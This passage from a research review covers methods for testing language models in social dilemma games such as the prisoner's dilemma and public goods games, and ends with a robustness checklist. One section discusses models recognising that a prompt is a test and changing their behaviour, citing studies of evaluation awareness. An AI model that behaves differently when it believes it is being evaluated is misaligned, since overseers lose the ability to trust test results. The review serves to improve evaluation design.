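At tiny stakes, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. Qwen and Grok did so at larger stakes as well. Han and colleagues couldn't establish why. The story may partly explain it, because it described a criminal interrogation, where a "cooperative" suspect could mean one who helps the police. But that wouldn't explain why the effect changed direction with the size of the stakes.

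Noisy choice doesn't easily explain Grok's results either. Under the logistic choice rule, larger payoffs make a player more consistent, which should push its cooperation rate further from 50 percent. But Grok went from mostly defecting at the smallest stakes to mostly cooperating at larger ones, so its rate crossed 50 percent.

The average across the five models moved by only 15 percentage points because some rose while others fell. Researchers should therefore report each model separately. They should also try at least two scales and avoid fractions unless the real task involves them.

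The games also used five languages, and within each model the effect of scale differed between languages by a factor of about two. The effect was largest in English for four of the five models. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the payoffs as penalties and then told the model to maximize its reward, so some apparent differences between languages may come from the instructions. Before comparing languages, an experimenter should have someone translate each prompt back and check that the goal is unchanged.

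### Who the model thinks it is playing

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) told models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or that they were playing themselves. The models played a two-player public goods game with 20 rounds, 10 points per round and a multiplier of 1.6. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3, so the claim that they were playing themselves was always false.

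When both players had instructions to prioritize collective welfare, telling the models they were playing against themselves lowered GPT-4o's average contribution by 2.3 points and Sonnet's by 0.4. When both had instructions to maximize their own payoff, it raised GPT-4o's average by 3.0 points and Sonnet's by 3.3. An experimenter who didn't control what the model was told about its partner could mistake a shift of this size for an effect of the assigned value.

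The selfish players' contributions may be sensible. If both players contribute everything, each gets 16 points, and if neither contributes, each keeps 10. A selfish model that expects its copy to make the same choice therefore has a reason to contribute. In some traces, the models mentioned that both players had similar reasoning abilities. This doesn't explain the lower contributions under the collective instruction.

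The effect also depended on the experimental setup. When Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the partner's name each round and no longer asked for reasoning, the average differences shrank to 1.3 points or less. In groups of four real copies, a Sonnet instructed to prioritize the common good contributed up to 2.5 points more when told who its partners were, the opposite of its response in the two-player game.

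A partner can affect how a model plays even when the model isn't told who the partner is. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) tested 276 pairings of 23 models in four games and found that similar models cooperated more with each other, which is another reason not to test a model only against copies of itself. The experimenter should first use the same description of the partner in every condition, then vary the description and the actual partner separately.

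### Tests that look like tests, and points that buy nothing

A prompt that describes a payoff table and an anonymous partner looks like an experiment. A model that recognizes this might behave better than usual, or might play to win because it treats the game as a puzzle.

There seems to be no direct evidence on how awareness of being tested affects models' behaviour in social dilemmas, and the evidence from other tests is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which steering models' awareness of being tested changed their safety-related behaviour, but the direction of the change differed between models. Experimenters therefore can't correct for the effect by assuming that models always cooperate more when they are aware of being tested.

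Realistic scenarios may make models less likely to suspect a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 showed much more awareness of being tested during traditional evaluations than during real use or simulations of it. For social dilemmas, an experimenter could put the same payoffs into an ordinary task, such as sharing a computing budget between teams, and compare the model's choices in the two versions. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that some awareness may be unavoidable, because a high-stakes task that no one would yet give a model is suspicious in itself.

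Researchers also disagree about how to handle payoffs when the model has nothing at stake. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* dropped the conversion of points into money on the grounds that models need no incentive. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) changed "points" to "cents" to give its models an incentive. But a model receives neither points nor cents, so the change affects only the wording.

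People choose differently when payoffs are real. In *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026), an online experiment with 1,195 people, hypothetical choices clustered around the equal split more than paid choices did. A model's equal split might likewise be the answer it gives when nothing is at stake, but there seems to be no direct evidence from social dilemmas. Han's results can't settle this, because larger numbers in a prompt don't raise the real stakes. A better experiment would let the model exchange points for something it needs for its assigned task, such as extra attempts at a problem, and compare its choices with those it makes when the points are worthless.

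### When people are the right comparison

Bin Tareaf also compared the twelve models with published results from people, who typically cooperate between 20 and 50 percent of the time in prisoner's dilemmas. None of the models fell in that range. Ten cooperated in 73 to 100 percent of rounds, and the other two in 0 and 7 percent.

In a ten-round public goods game, eight of the 11 models with enough data began by contributing close to half their money, the human average. People's contributions then usually fall to about 15 percent, but no model ended near that level, and seven gave more in the last round than in the first. Letting players fine one another raised contributions in an experiment with people, but lowered them in four of the nine models for which a comparison was possible.

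The models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results may not apply to the strongest models. The human data came mostly from students in Europe, North America and Israel, and other populations play some of these games differently.

Human likeness is the right standard when a model stands in for people, for example to predict how a fishing community would respond to a new quota. Even then, matching people's average cooperation rate isn't enough, because a simple learning program with no knowledge of people cooperated in 42 percent of rounds, well inside the human range. The model should also reproduce how people's play changes over time and how much individuals differ.

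A test of whether a model acts on an assigned value should judge its moves against those the value requires. A model told to seek the largest total should cooperate in every round of Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, so a human-like cooperation rate of 40 percent would be a failure. Similarly, a model that manages a shared resource shouldn't imitate people who manage it badly, such as Ostrom's subjects when they couldn't talk.

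### A checklist for running or reviewing a study

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues for checking how much results depend on details of the setup. These checks cover the problems above for tests of assigned values.

- **Comprehension test:** Ask questions that require the same calculation as the decision, and ask about the record of past moves.
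- **No-value control:** Run the same game without the value instruction, including a condition where the model's usual move helps nobody.
- **Reversed labels:** Swap the names and order of the moves. The model's choices should follow the payoffs.
- **Reworded story:** Include a version without textbook names and one that resembles ordinary work. Remove suggested answers from both.
- **Varied payoffs:** Multiply all the payoffs by the same number, which shouldn't change the choice. Then change them so that the assigned value requires a different move, which should.
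- **Several partner types:** Use copies, other models and scripted partners, and keep the description of the partner constant.
- **Repeated runs:** Repeat whole games, count each game as one result, and report the spread for each model.
- **Current model versions:** Name the exact version and rerun the main conditions when it changes. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7 percent of rounds and its successor Qwen2.5-7B in all of them.
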